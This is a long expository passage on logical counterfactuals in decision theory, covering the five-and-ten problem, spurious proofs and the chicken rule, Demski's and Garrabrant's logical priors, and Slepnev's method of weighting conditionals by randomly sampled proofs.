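Starting both lists with 0 gives the right answer in this problem only because of the tie-break. If the payoffs were the other way round, the same agent would still take the $10 note and get the lower payoff. Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent is guaranteed to take the best action in every simple universe of this type if and only if its list for each action starts with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible.

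### The chicken rule

Starting with an impossibly high payoff means that the agent would take any action that PA proves it does not take. Nesov had already stated this as an explicit rule in 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev called it playing chicken with the universe, and his agent with a halting oracle begins with it:

1. If PA proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
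2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a u such that PA proves A()=a → U()=u.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 yields 0. It also proves that taking the $10 yields 10, so it would prove A()≠10. The agent would then take the $10, making A()≠10 false, which is why the Löb argument fails. If PA is sound, it proves no falsehoods, so the only provable payoffs are 5 for the $5 note and 10 for the $10 note, and the agent takes the $10.

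Reasoning outside PA, we can conclude that the agent takes the $10, but only because we assume that PA is sound. PA proves neither its own soundness nor which note the agent takes. We could therefore add either A()=5 or A()=10 to PA as an axiom without creating a contradiction. Each addition gives the agent a consistent theory of what follows from that action, though one of the two theories is false.

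Together, the oracle and the chicken rule give a clear definition of the best action. If PA proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest proven payoff. No computer can run such an agent, since halting oracles do not exist. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they want to define what choosing the best action means, and a definition need not be a practical algorithm.

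Benson-Tilsen is less comfortable with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He does not know whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent with credences. Under the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number.

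The rule can also distort the agent's view of an action. Suppose action 2 always pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0. Intuitively, action 1 is better, because if PA is sound, it never proves that an agent with the chicken rule won't take some action. But the agent takes action 2:

1. Suppose PA proves that action 1 pays 0.
2. The agent would then prefer action 2, and would return 1 only because of the chicken rule.
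3. The chicken rule applies to action 1 only if PA proves A()≠1, and in that case action 1 pays 0.
4. So if PA proves that action 1 pays 0, then action 1 pays 0. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves that action 1 pays 0.

PA proves exactly one payoff for each action here, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls such a problem "fully informative" and gives a sense in which a proof-based agent is optimal on it. But that sense uses the provable conditionals as the standard, so the agent counts as optimal despite its error.

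### Harmless spurious proofs

An agent can find a spurious proof and still choose well, as long as the proof does not lead it away from the best action. In an example from Slepnev's 2012 post, the branch with the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, so action 1 is the best action. The agent may choose it because of the spurious proof instead of the natural one, but it loses nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein's version of proof-based UDT can tolerate spurious proofs without an explicit chicken rule. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks the actions in order and returns the first one that PA proves to lead to that payoff. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem it checks the $10 note before the $5 note. PA proves that taking the $10 note yields the top payoff of 10, so the agent takes it. PA can also prove that the agent does this, so it proves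 A()≠5 and hence the spurious conditional A()=5 → U()=10. This doesn't affect the choice, because the agent returns its action before it checks the $5 note.

This holds more generally. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best payoff on the list. The search therefore ends while the agent is still checking the best payoff. If PA is sound, the search does not end with the untaken action, so it ends with another action that PA proves to give the best payoff. The agent takes that action and receives the proven payoff. Such an agent therefore either gets the best payoff on the list or finds no spurious proofs.

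Demski and Garrabrant describe something similar in people. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would mean, such as "I'd have to be blind!" She still takes the $10, so the absurd prediction does no harm. The formal agent goes wrong when its absurd prediction is about the $10.

### A test against causal counterfactuals

A theory of counterfactuals can be judged by whether it avoids bad choices, and also by whether its counterfactuals follow the same laws as those in better-understood fields, such as causal models. In a causal model, an equation determines each variable from the others. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one replaces its equation with that value and solves the equations again. David Galles and Judea Pearl published three axioms for such counterfactuals in 1998, and a participant at a MIRI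 workshop in May 2015 proposed them as a sanity check for logical counterfactuals.

The test replaces "if x were so, y would be so" with "PA proves x → y".

- Effectiveness: if we set a variable to a value, it has that value. In the logical version, PA proves x → x, which is always true.
- Composition: if setting x already brings about w, then also setting w changes nothing else. In the logical version, if PA proves x → w, then it proves (x and w) → y exactly when it proves x → y. This holds as well. The same statement without "PA proves" is a truth of elementary logic, and PA can combine the conditionals it has proved.
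- Reversibility: if setting x and w brings about y, and setting x and y brings about w, then setting x alone brings about y. In the logical version, if PA proves (x and w) → y and (x and y) → w, it should prove x → y. This can fail.

The axiom fails, for example, when x is true and y and w are both false, because its two assumptions are then vacuously true but x → y is false. This can happen in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, where PA proves that A() and agent2() return the same answer. Let x be 0 = 0, y be "A() returns 2", and w be "agent2() returns 2". Then y and w imply each other, but if both programs return 1, x → y is false and PA does not prove it. When PA proves both assumptions, it proves the conclusion exactly when it also proves that if x is true, then y or w is true.

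This failure is not very damaging. The reversibility axiom concerns loops, in which two variables affect each other, and Galles and Pearl assumed that the equations always have exactly one solution. A loop with two solutions would violate the axiom in a causal model too, and "both programs return the same answer" allows two solutions.

The successes are also weak evidence for the translation into provable implications. If PA proves that x is false, it proves x → y for every y, so all three axioms hold for spurious conditionals. A causal model gives each variable exactly one value after an intervention, so an action cannot lead to both 5 and 10. The translation loses this property, and none of the three axioms restores it.

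### Where the rule gives no answer

A proof-based agent can evaluate an action only if it has a proof of that action's payoff. Slepnev's agent with the oracle is supposed to "break down and cry" if PA proves no payoff for some action. Soares and Fallenstein's agent returns the first action on its list if PA proves no payoff for any of them. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested treating an action without a provable payoff as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program, but he did not want to call the result optimal. Unprovable payoffs often arise in games where the players' positions differ, and he had no good solution for those.

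Soares and Fallenstein expect the same problem in environments that involve chance, and wherever PA is too weak to settle the outcome. PA may well be too weak when other agents search for proofs about what the agent will do. To predict such an opponent, the agent might have to prove that the opponent's search will fail, which means proving that a sentence is unprovable in PA. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, this would also prove that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. For the same reason, the agent has no proof to act on if the better action depends on whether PA is consistent.

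Without an oracle, the agent also gets no answer when the relevant proof is too long to find. Suppose action 1 pays $100 if the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 and nothing otherwise, while action 2 pays $5. PA can prove what the digit is, but no feasible search would find the proof. Someone who assigns probability 1/10 to a 7 would value action 1 at $10 and take it. Slepnev's 2010 agent can prove a payoff only for action 2, so it takes the $5.

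## A prior over complete, consistent theories

To value the bet on pi at $10, an agent needs credences about facts it cannot work out. One way to get them is to imagine a random process that answers every mathematical question. The credence in a sentence is the chance that the process labels it true. If the answers never contradict one another, the credences are coherent.

Logicians call a set of sentences a theory. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. If PA is sound, it is incomplete, because it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency. A complete, consistent theory settles every sentence in its language, though some of the sentences it proves may be false of the natural numbers.

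### Building a theory at random

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), builds such a theory one sentence at a time:

1. Start with no sentences.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a version in which a sentence of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its chance of being drawn next.

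The process never ends, but it settles any given sentence after finitely many draws. The sentence has the same positive chance of being drawn each time, so it eventually comes up. If it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, the process keeps it. Otherwise, those sentences already refute it, and the process will keep its negation when that is drawn.

Suppose the only candidates are p, q, and "p and q are not both true", all equally long. Any two are compatible, but all three together are not, so the process keeps the first two it draws and rejects the last. Each candidate has probability 2/3. The process keeps both p and q with probability 1/3, so the conditional probability of q given p is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

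Demski proves that the process always gives coherent credences. For example, a sentence provable from logic alone gets probability 1, because it never contradicts the kept sentences. But no computer can run the process exactly, because no general method decides whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore estimates a sentence's probability by sampling. Each sample draws sentences until it reaches the target sentence or its negation, and drops any draw found to cause a contradiction within a time limit that rises with every sample. Every contradiction can be found in finite time, so faulty samples become rare and the estimate approaches the true probability.

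*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a similar construction by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano. The construction goes through all possible axioms one by one. It skips any axiom that the theory so far proves or refutes, and otherwise adds either the axiom or its negation at random. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms gets a positive probability, and conditional probabilities such as that of "PA is consistent" given PA are well behaved. PA has infinitely many axioms, and Slepnev left the extension to such theories as an exercise.

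*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* credits Fallenstein with a version for limited computing power, in which every sentence starts at probability 1/2. The process revises its choices when it finds contradictions. According to the paper, it eventually settles on a consistent set of choices for the first m sentences, because later contradictions change only the choices for sentences further down the list. The limit is again a complete, consistent theory.

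Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant later modified Demski's process to draw computer programs instead of sentences. As *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains, each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps either the whole list or none of it. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, this has the advantage of giving certain infinite lists positive probability. For example, a short program can print all the axioms of PA, so the process can add them all in a single draw.

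### How a refuted antecedent loses its probability

Demski's process starts without any axioms of arithmetic, so A()=1 has a positive probability even if it is false, since it might be the first sentence drawn. An agent could therefore condition on A()=1, but the result would be of little use, because in many of the random theories the symbols for addition and multiplication do not behave like addition and multiplication. To learn what its actions lead to, the agent also has to condition on the axioms of arithmetic, and if A() returns 2, those axioms refute A()=1.

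In the example with three candidates, let p be A()=1, and let the other two be axioms that together refute it. The probability of p is 2/3 before the agent accepts either axiom, 1/2 after it accepts one, and 0 after it accepts both. Conditioning on p then means dividing zero by zero, so the prior can evaluate the action only while the agent has yet to accept at least one of these axioms.

Every coherent prior that is certain of PA's axioms has this problem. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes such a prior as the credences a reasoner would have after thinking forever.

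If Demski's sampler runs for a finite time and a refutation of A()=1 is too long for it to find, it treats A()=1 like any sentence that nothing refutes, and its estimate stays above zero. But Garrabrant and colleagues object that convergence in the limit does not constrain the estimates along the way. An approximation could give a sentence arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof, then jump to 1, and still converge.

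Inductive coherence, the proposed remedy, requires that if a fast program can list an endless series of theorems, the approximation's probabilities for them approach 1 along the series, even if their proofs are far too long to find. This improves predictions of long computations, but it also makes an agent's credence in an action it won't take approach 0 sooner. Suppose an agent faces a series of similar problems and always declines action 1, and a fast program can list the sentences that state this. The agent's credence that it will take action 1 then approaches 0 before it can prove anything about its choice.

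A weaker consistency test might avoid ruling out false antecedents. At the 2013 workshop, Slepnev and others tried accepting any theory that had no short proof of a contradiction. But a theory could pass this test and then fail it whether the process took the next sentence as true or false, so the process could get stuck. They considered adjusting the probabilities afterwards but dropped the idea because they saw no way to guarantee that the probabilities would converge.

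### Starting from the false sentence

In 2015 Garrabrant proposed a procedure that starts by assuming a false sentence φ and then adjusts the rest of mathematics to fit it. He had previously tried to describe counterfactual worlds in which every sentence is either true or false. Such worlds have a sharp boundary between sentences that keep their actual truth values and sentences that don't, and φ and ψ might both be true in a world where "φ and ψ" is false. He hoped that using probabilities would let sentences shift gradually towards their actual truth values as they became less related to φ.

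The procedure needs a sentence φ that does not contradict itself. It also uses true arithmetic, the set of all true sentences about the natural numbers.

1. Start with a theory T₀ that contains only φ.
2. Draw a sentence t at random, with weight 2^−ℓ if t takes ℓ bits to encode.
3. Add t to the theory if it is consistent with true arithmetic and also consistent with the theory so far. Otherwise leave the theory as it is.
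4. Repeat forever, and let T∞ be the set of all sentences kept, including φ.

P(ψ|φ) is the probability that ψ follows from T∞. Despite the notation, the procedure never divides by the probability of φ, so P(ψ|φ) does not become 0/0 when φ is false.

Garrabrant proves that P(·|φ) is a probability distribution on complete theories by showing that the theory T∞ produced by each run is consistent and, with probability 1, complete. T∞ is consistent because each step preserves consistency, and a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences, all present at some finite stage. To show completeness, he uses the fact that for any sentence ψ, either ψ or ¬ψ is consistent with true arithmetic. If ψ is, then with probability 1 the procedure eventually draws it, and adds it if it is consistent with the theory so far. If it isn't, the theory already proves ¬ψ. In both cases T∞ proves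 ψ or ¬ψ, and the same argument works if ¬ψ is the sentence consistent with true arithmetic. The credences are therefore coherent, and φ gets probability 1 because it is in the theory from the start.

True arithmetic is complete, so a sentence is consistent with it exactly when the sentence is true. Therefore, if φ is false, every other falsehood in T∞ follows from φ together with truths. If φ is true, T∞ proves exactly the truths of arithmetic, so the actual payoff of the action the agent takes gets probability 1.

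Even a computer that runs forever cannot approximate these probabilities, as it can Demski's prior, because true arithmetic is too complex. Garrabrant suggested replacing true arithmetic with PA, or with a complete theory drawn from a prior that a computer can approximate.

### What happens to the rival conditionals

Suppose φ is false. Then φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ are both vacuously true, so both are consistent with true arithmetic. If the procedure draws φ → ψ first and keeps it, the theory proves ψ, because it already contains φ. Adding φ → ¬ψ would make the theory prove ¬ψ as well, so the procedure rejects it. If the procedure draws φ → ¬ψ first and keeps it, it rejects φ → ψ for the same reason.

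Suppose a toy language has only these two conditionals as candidates, with φ → ψ at 10 bits and φ → ¬ψ at 12. The first has weight 2^−10 and the second 2^−12, so the first is four times as likely to be drawn before the other. This gives ψ a probability of 4/5 and ¬ψ a probability of 1/5. Demski's process, which does not start from φ, would keep both conditionals and so refute φ. In Garrabrant's procedure, the two conditionals exclude each other because each has to fit with the supposition that φ is true, which is also why people take them to be alternatives.

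Ruling out two different payoffs in the same theory is slightly harder than ruling out a sentence and its negation, because U()=5 and U()=10 conflict only given some arithmetic, including 5 ≠ 10. If the procedure keeps A()=1 → U()=5 and A()=1 → U()=10 before it has that arithmetic, it will later have to reject a truth that would expose the conflict. In the resulting theory, U() returns both 5 and 10. This is probably rare, because the procedure tends to reach a sentence as short as 5 ≠ 10 early.

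The four-to-one odds come entirely from a two-bit difference in length, which may have nothing to do with what φ would bring about. In binary, 5 is 101 and 10 is 1010. If two rival conditionals differ only in these numerals, the one with the payoff of 5 is one bit shorter and is selected with probability 2/3.

### What other true sentences change

The full procedure draws from all sentences, so it can draw a true consequent without a conditional. Suppose that ¬ψ is true and takes 8 bits. In units of 2^−12, φ → ψ has weight 4, φ → ¬ψ has weight 1 and ¬ψ has weight 16. Including ¬ψ lowers the probability of ψ from 4/5 to 4/21, or about 0.19. If ψ is true instead and takes 8 bits, its probability rises to 20/21.

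Garrabrant expected true sentences to have high probabilities in general. This is desirable for facts unrelated to φ, since the number of primes below 100 should not change when an agent picks up a different banknote. But the actual payoff is also a fact, so if the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10, the sentence U()=10 is true. If the procedure draws that sentence early, it will conclude that taking the $5 would also have paid $10.

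He hoped that simple truths would prevent such errors. If φ and ψ are complicated but φ → ψ has a simple proof, the procedure will probably keep many short truths before it considers ψ. If these include the premises of the proof, ψ follows. This would fit the conjecture that short proofs pick out the correct counterfactuals. It would not depend on the details of a proof system, because the procedure uses only logical consequence. A simple proof of φ → ψ would also, correctly, make ψ likely given φ without making φ likely given ψ.

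But simple truths can also refute φ. A few basic axioms about addition and multiplication are enough to prove what any halting program returns, and so to refute A()=5 if the agent returns 10. The procedure's consistency test considers proofs of any length, so it has to reject at least one of these axioms, and the simple proof that the $5 note pays 5 may need a rejected axiom. Garrabrant said that he did not know whether any of his reasons for the proposal were true, and that his intuitions about its results might be very wrong.

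Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem shows how much can depend on the length of a sentence. Suppose A() and agent2() both return 2, so that the agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000. To evaluate taking one box, start from A()=1. Two truths now compete:

- "agent2() returns 2", in which case the agent's one box is empty.
- "A() and agent2() return the same answer", in which case the box contains $1,000,000.

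If these are the only candidates and the sentence about both programs is k bits longer, that sentence comes first with probability 1/(1 + 2^k). When k is 2, this probability is 1/5, and taking one box is worth $200,000, far more than the $1,000 for taking two. When k is 10, it is 1/1025, and taking one box is worth about $976, so the agent prefers two boxes. The gap would usually be much more than 10 bits, because the sentence about both programs has to contain the code of both. Further true sentences could change the result, but the procedure does not specially protect the link between the programs.

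Preferring short sentences is a problem for Demski's prior as well. Hahn reports an objection by Christiano about 10^100 logically unrelated statements. If an agent learns that exactly 90 per cent are true, it should give each a credence of about 0.9. Demski's process instead settles the first 2 × 10^99 or so by fair coin tosses, until 10^99 are false, and then makes all the rest true. Statements with short descriptions tend to come first, so their probabilities stay near 1/2.

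The version that draws programs seems to have a related weakness. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* gives an argument, which it describes as incomplete, that this version cannot learn that a coin lands on one side 30 per cent of the time. Programs that predict every toss are often wrong, and the process eliminates them. A program that makes its first prediction at toss N cannot be wrong before then. When N is large, such programs outweigh the ones that have predicted well all along.

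### Conditioning as evidential decision theory

An evidential decision theorist evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on logical counterfactuals, regards doing this with a prior over logic as the logical counterpart of evidential decision theory. The prior could be, for example, a version of Demski's for bounded reasoners.

He counted proof-based UDT as a special case, which recommends an action if every reasonable prior would agree and otherwise recommends nothing. Suppose PA proves A()=a → U()=u. Then every coherent prior that assigns probability 1 to PA's axioms gives probability 0 to A()=a together with any other payoff, so P(U()=u | A()=a) is 1 as long as A()=a has positive probability. A prior can give each action of Slepnev's agent with the halting oracle a positive probability, because PA does not prove which action the agent takes. Where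 PA proves no payoff for an action, priors may assign different probabilities to the payoffs, and the proof-based agent has no proof to base a recommendation on.

The two methods therefore share some mistakes. In the problem where the chicken rule leads PA to prove that action 1 pays 0, every such prior also assigns probability 1 to that payoff. Changing the prior helps only if the new one assigns probability below 1 to some of PA's theorems. Eisenstat reached the same conclusion from a counterexample like the one in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent.

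A logical counterpart of causal decision theory would need a network that shows which mathematical facts depend on which. Eisenstat knew of little work that defines one. An easy way to build one is to put the mathematical facts in any order that starts with the agent's decision, and let each fact depend on all the earlier ones. He said this works wherever proof-based UDT works but fails on the same counterexample, because it treats everything that provably follows from the action as an effect of it. He doubted that mathematical facts have an objective order, and thought it absurd that 417 × 596 = 248,532 should come either before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

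Demski was sceptical of logical causality for a long time because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he recalls gradually realising that Eisenstat did not think this question had to be answered first. Eisenstat saw counterfactuals as a more general framework than conditional probability, able to express reasoning that people consider correct but that conditioning cannot capture. Demski compares the framework to the probability axioms, which one can use without knowing the objectively correct beliefs for every situation.

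## Credences from randomly sampled proofs

A prior that gives weight only to consistent theories can't be used to evaluate an untaken action once arithmetic is accepted. At a MIRI workshop in September 2013, Slepnev and Paul Christiano looked for a prior that would also give weight to inconsistent theories whose contradictions nobody had found yet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes their two failed attempts before they turned from whole theories to individual proofs.

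### Two attempts that failed

In the first attempt, Slepnev and Christiano relaxed the consistency test in the construction by Fallenstein and Christiano, so that a theory passed if it had no short proof of a contradiction. The relaxed process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means up to 1,000 symbols, and the process has to decide a sentence X. If adding X gives the theory an 800-symbol proof of a contradiction, and adding ¬X gives it a different one of the same length, the process can add neither. But the theory it has built so far may still pass, because refuting it means combining both proofs, which takes over 1,600 symbols. With no length limit on the test, the process never gets stuck like this, because the combined proof would already have ruled the theory out.

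*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* contains a rule that has no dead ends. It assigns every sentence true or false by a fair coin toss, then conditions on there being no contradiction of length D or less. To evaluate an action, it uses the largest D at which the action still has positive probability. In a simple problem, the payoff of each action has a short proof and what the agent does has a long one, so the rule finds the payoff before it refutes the action. A commenter suspected that the probabilities of some sentences never converge as D grows, and nobody in the discussion could prove otherwise.

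In the second attempt, Slepnev and Christiano scored complete theories that might be inconsistent. They imagined a long list of local consistency constraints, such as "the theory does not contain both X and ¬X" for a particular X. The "quality" of a theory is the probability that it satisfies a constraint drawn at random from the list. A consistent theory satisfies every constraint, so its quality is 1. The quality of a statement is the highest quality of any theory that contains it.

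This gives a definition of counterfactual implication. A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A, so that adding B costs nothing. The definition fails when A is PA and B is the statement that PA is consistent, written Con(PA):

1. PA is consistent, so its quality is 1.
2. PA together with Con(PA) is also consistent, so its quality is 1, and PA counterfactually implies Con(PA).
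3. By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA). PA together with ¬Con(PA) is therefore consistent as well, and its quality is 1.
4. PA counterfactually implies ¬Con(PA) too.

The same happens with any statement that PA leaves open, because the definition requires only that B be compatible with the best theories that contain A, and B and ¬B can each meet that requirement.

### Comparing the lengths of proofs

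Natural proofs derive an action's payoff from the universe program, while spurious ones typically go through the agent's whole run to show that it takes some other action. Slepnev suggested that natural proofs look right to people because they do not simulate the agent in full. Since a full simulation takes many steps, he next considered weighting conditionals by the length of their proofs.

One could give each conditional a credence P(L) that falls as its proof length L rises. But in a complicated problem all the relevant proofs may be long. If the credence halves with every bit, two rival conditionals with proofs of 1,000 and 1,003 bits both get credences below 10^−300. The first is still eight times as likely as the second, though, and an agent can use that ratio. Slepnev's formula takes a set of conditionals that one assumes to exclude each other, with proof lengths L₁, L₂ and so on,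 and divides each weight by the total:

P(L₁) / (P(L₁) + P(L₂) + …)

The two rivals now get credences of 8/9 and 1/9. Slepnev noticed that the formula looks like Bayes' theorem, which also divides the weight of one hypothesis by the total weight of all of them. He looked for a random process that would make the formula a real application of the theorem.

### Sampling arrows

The process works as follows:

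1. Draw a string of symbols at random, with a probability that depends on its length.
2. Discard it if it is not a valid proof in PA.
3. If the proof's last line has the form X → Y, treat it as an arrow from X to Y.
4. To evaluate action a, keep only the arrows from A()=a to some statement of the form U()=u.
5. The credence in U()=u given A()=a is the chance that one of these arrows ends at U()=u.

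If w(a, u) is the total weight of all valid proofs of A()=a → U()=u, then

P(U()=u | A()=a) = w(a, u) / Σᵥ w(a, v)

where v ranges over all the payoffs. Slepnev did not specify how the weight depends on length. A simple choice is to toss a fair coin for each bit, using a code that marks where a proof ends, so that any particular proof of L bits has weight 2^−L.

*Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (2021) uses random proofs for a different purpose, in a language-understanding program. The program draws the number of steps in a proof from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, then picks a rule for each step. The steps may form several disconnected pieces, so the program conditions on the result being a valid proof. It needs only the ratios between the weights of proofs. Slepnev's credences also need only these ratios, so there is no need to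 work out how often a random string is a valid proof.

Among random searches that prove some payoff for action 1, the credence of a payoff is the fraction that prove that payoff. Each conditional that counts gives one payoff, so the credences sum to 1, even if PA proves both A()=1 → U()=5 and A()=1 → U()=10. These credences differ from the probabilities that the two conditionals are true, which would both be 1.

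Refuting the antecedent does not cause a division by zero, because the denominator is the weight of all proofs that lead from A()=1 to a payoff, not the probability of A()=1. If PA proves A()≠1, there are more of these proofs, because A()≠1 implies every conditional whose antecedent is A()=1.

If PA is consistent, it proves only one outcome for the action the agent takes. Suppose A() returns 2 and U() returns 10. PA proves both facts by tracing the programs' execution. If it also proved A()=2 → U()=5, it would prove that U() returns both 5 and 10, which is a contradiction. So every provable conditional from A()=2 to a value of U() gives U()=10, and that outcome gets credence 1. Benson-Tilsen shows the same for agents with a halting oracle, using the stronger assumption that PA is sound.

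An agent can approximate these credences with a finite search. Suppose it has checked some of the possible strings and found arrows from A()=a with total weight W, of which weight w ends at U()=u. Let r be the total weight of the strings it has not checked. The true credence is lowest if all of r belongs to arrows to other payoffs, and highest if all of r belongs to arrows to u:

w/(W + r) ≤ P(U()=u | A()=a) ≤ (w + r)/(W + r)

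The gap between the bounds is r/(W + r). Once the agent has found one relevant proof, W is positive, and the gap shrinks towards 0 as the search continues. Demski's sampler has no such guarantee, because a theory it has accepted may still turn out to be contradictory, whereas a valid proof stays valid. But the search can take an enormous number of samples, since random sampling produces a particular 20-bit proof about once in a million draws and a particular 30-bit proof about once in a billion.

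Slepnev also thought this resembled how people reason about unproved statements. People expect a certain method to yield a proof, try the obvious versions, and become less confident when these fail. He compared this to Bayesian updating on the proofs one has seen.

The list of possible payoffs has to be limited in advance. If PA refutes an action, the action has arrows to every payoff, including extremely large ones. A number with k binary digits can be nearly as large as 2^k, but if each digit takes one bit, writing the number once in a proof divides the proof's weight by only 2^k. If the proof needs the number just once or twice, the large payoffs together make the action's expected value infinite. The five-and-ten program avoids this by considering only 0, 5 and 10.

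### The five-and-ten choice in numbers

Slepnev thought that, with PA as the only theory, this method gives the same answers as the earlier proof-based versions of UDT. This is clearly true when every proof the agent finds is natural, because each action then has one payoff with credence 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest proven payoff. When the agent also finds spurious proofs, the result depends on the lengths of the proofs.

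Suppose that each outcome in the five-and-ten problem has one proof, and that a proof L bits long is sampled with weight 2^−L. The only proof about the $5 note shows that it pays 5, so taking it is worth 5. For the $10 note, suppose the natural proof of "take ten, get 10" is 20 bits long and a spurious proof of "take ten, get 0" is 30 bits long. The natural proof is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely to be sampled, so the credences are 1024/1025 for getting 10 and 1/1025 for getting 0. Taking the $10 is worth 10 × 1024/1025, or about 9.99. If the spurious proof is only 18 bits long, it is four times as likely as the natural one. Taking the $10 is then worth 10 × 1/5 = 2, and the agent takes the $5.

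| Length of spurious proof | Credence in 10 | Credence in 0 | Value of taking the $10 | Preferred note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1024/1025 | 1/1025 | 9.99 | $10 |
| 22 bits | 4/5 | 1/5 | 8 | $10 |
| 20 bits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | tie |
| 18 bits | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2 | $5 |

Real proofs in PA are much longer than this, but adding 1,000 bits to both lengths would leave the table unchanged.

An agent that chooses by these credences can't be in the situation of the first two rows. It would take the $10, which would make "take ten, get 0" false, and if PA is consistent it does not prove this falsehood. The spurious proof would not exist, and the credence in 10 would be exactly 1. The figure of 1024/1025 applies to an observer evaluating some other program that left the $10 behind. The agent can be in the situation of the last row, because there it takes the $5, which makes the spurious conditional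 vacuously true. This can happen if a long computation lengthens only the natural proof, as in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

A spurious proof can mislead the agent even if it is longer than the natural one. If the false payoff is −100 instead of 0 and the spurious proof is 22 bits long, taking the $10 is worth 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 100 = −12. The agent therefore takes the $5, which again makes the spurious conditional vacuously true. An agent that tried short proofs first would stop at the natural proof and take the $10.

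Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem is more favourable to the method. Suppose that A() and agent2() both return 1, so the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. There are two ways to prove what taking both boxes would pay:

- Show that A() and agent2() return the same answer. The predictor would then have left the first box empty, and taking both would pay $1,000.
- Run agent2() and find that it returns 1. The first box is then full, and taking both would pay $1,001,000.

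Garrabrant's procedure tends to favour the sentence "agent2() returns 1" because it is short. The proof of this sentence, however, has to contain a full run of agent2(), which is long if agent2() is itself a long search. If the second proof is k bits longer than the first, taking both boxes is worth

$1,000 + $1,000,000/(1 + 2^k)

When k is 10, this is about $1,976, and the agent is right to stay with one box. But if agent2() looks nothing like A(), the proof that they return the same answer may be longer than a run of either.

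### How the proof system changes the odds

All these figures depend on how one writes proofs down. In *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, Garrabrant objects that equivalent proof systems can give very different proof lengths, so any definition based on length depends on formal details that seem irrelevant.

A proof's weight also depends on the unit used to measure its length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* measures proofs in characters instead of lines, because the first line of a three-line proof could be too long for any physical computer. If each character takes 8 bits, one extra character divides a proof's weight by 256 when weight halves with every bit, but only by 2 when it halves with every character.

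The choice of proof system matters when proofs are weighted by 2^−L, although logicians usually regard it as unimportant. Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that the standard systems can translate each other's proofs with at most a polynomial increase in length. Such an increase is small enough to ignore for most questions about proof length, but it can greatly change the weights. If a translation squared every length, proofs of 20 and 30 bits would become proofs of 400 and 900 bits, and the odds between them would go from 2^10 to 2^500. If it squared only the length of the natural proof and not that of the spurious one, it would reverse the agent's choice.

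Other changes of format can make proofs even longer. According to Pudlák, proofs can grow exponentially if they have to be trees, which must derive an intermediate result again each time they use it. The "cut" rule lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Gentzen showed that any proof can do without this rule, but the proof may become longer than any fixed tower of exponentials allows. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes an inference by George Boolos that has a short derivation in a standard system but only unimaginably long ones without cuts.

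Such extremes may be uncommon. *Studying proof data with proof theory* also examined mathlib, a large library of formal proofs, and found that 74 per cent of the cuts there organise a proof without shortening it. But an agent that uses weights of 2^−L can go wrong because of a saving of only a few bits.

Even if the rules of proof were fixed, proof lengths could still vary, because the same theory can have different sets of axioms. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) compares two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, which deals with the natural numbers and addition but not multiplication. Both sets prove exactly the same sentences. One includes induction for every formula. The other replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime p, which states that every number leaves a remainder between 0 and p − 1 when divided by p.

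Pakhomov and Daoud consider the sentence that division with remainder works for every divisor up to 2^(2^n). Its proof grows in length only polynomially in n if induction is available. Without induction, the proof has to use an axiom about a large prime, and that axiom alone has more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols, which is over two billion when n is 5.

A much simpler change, adding a theorem as an axiom, can alter the odds in PA. If the agent takes the $5, "take ten, get 0" is a theorem, so making it an axiom does not change what PA proves. But the sentence now has a one-line proof, while "take ten, get 10" still needs several lines.

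A commenter on *should logical probabilities be updateless too* saw a use for this. If an agent could cite theorems it already knows without adding to the proof's length, agents with different knowledge would have different ideas about which dependencies are natural. This is plausible for theorems about the environment. But if the agent's known theorems include A()≠10, it can prove in a step or two that taking the $10 yields any given payoff, and the credences depend mostly on how long each payoff is when written out.

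### Many proofs of the same sentence

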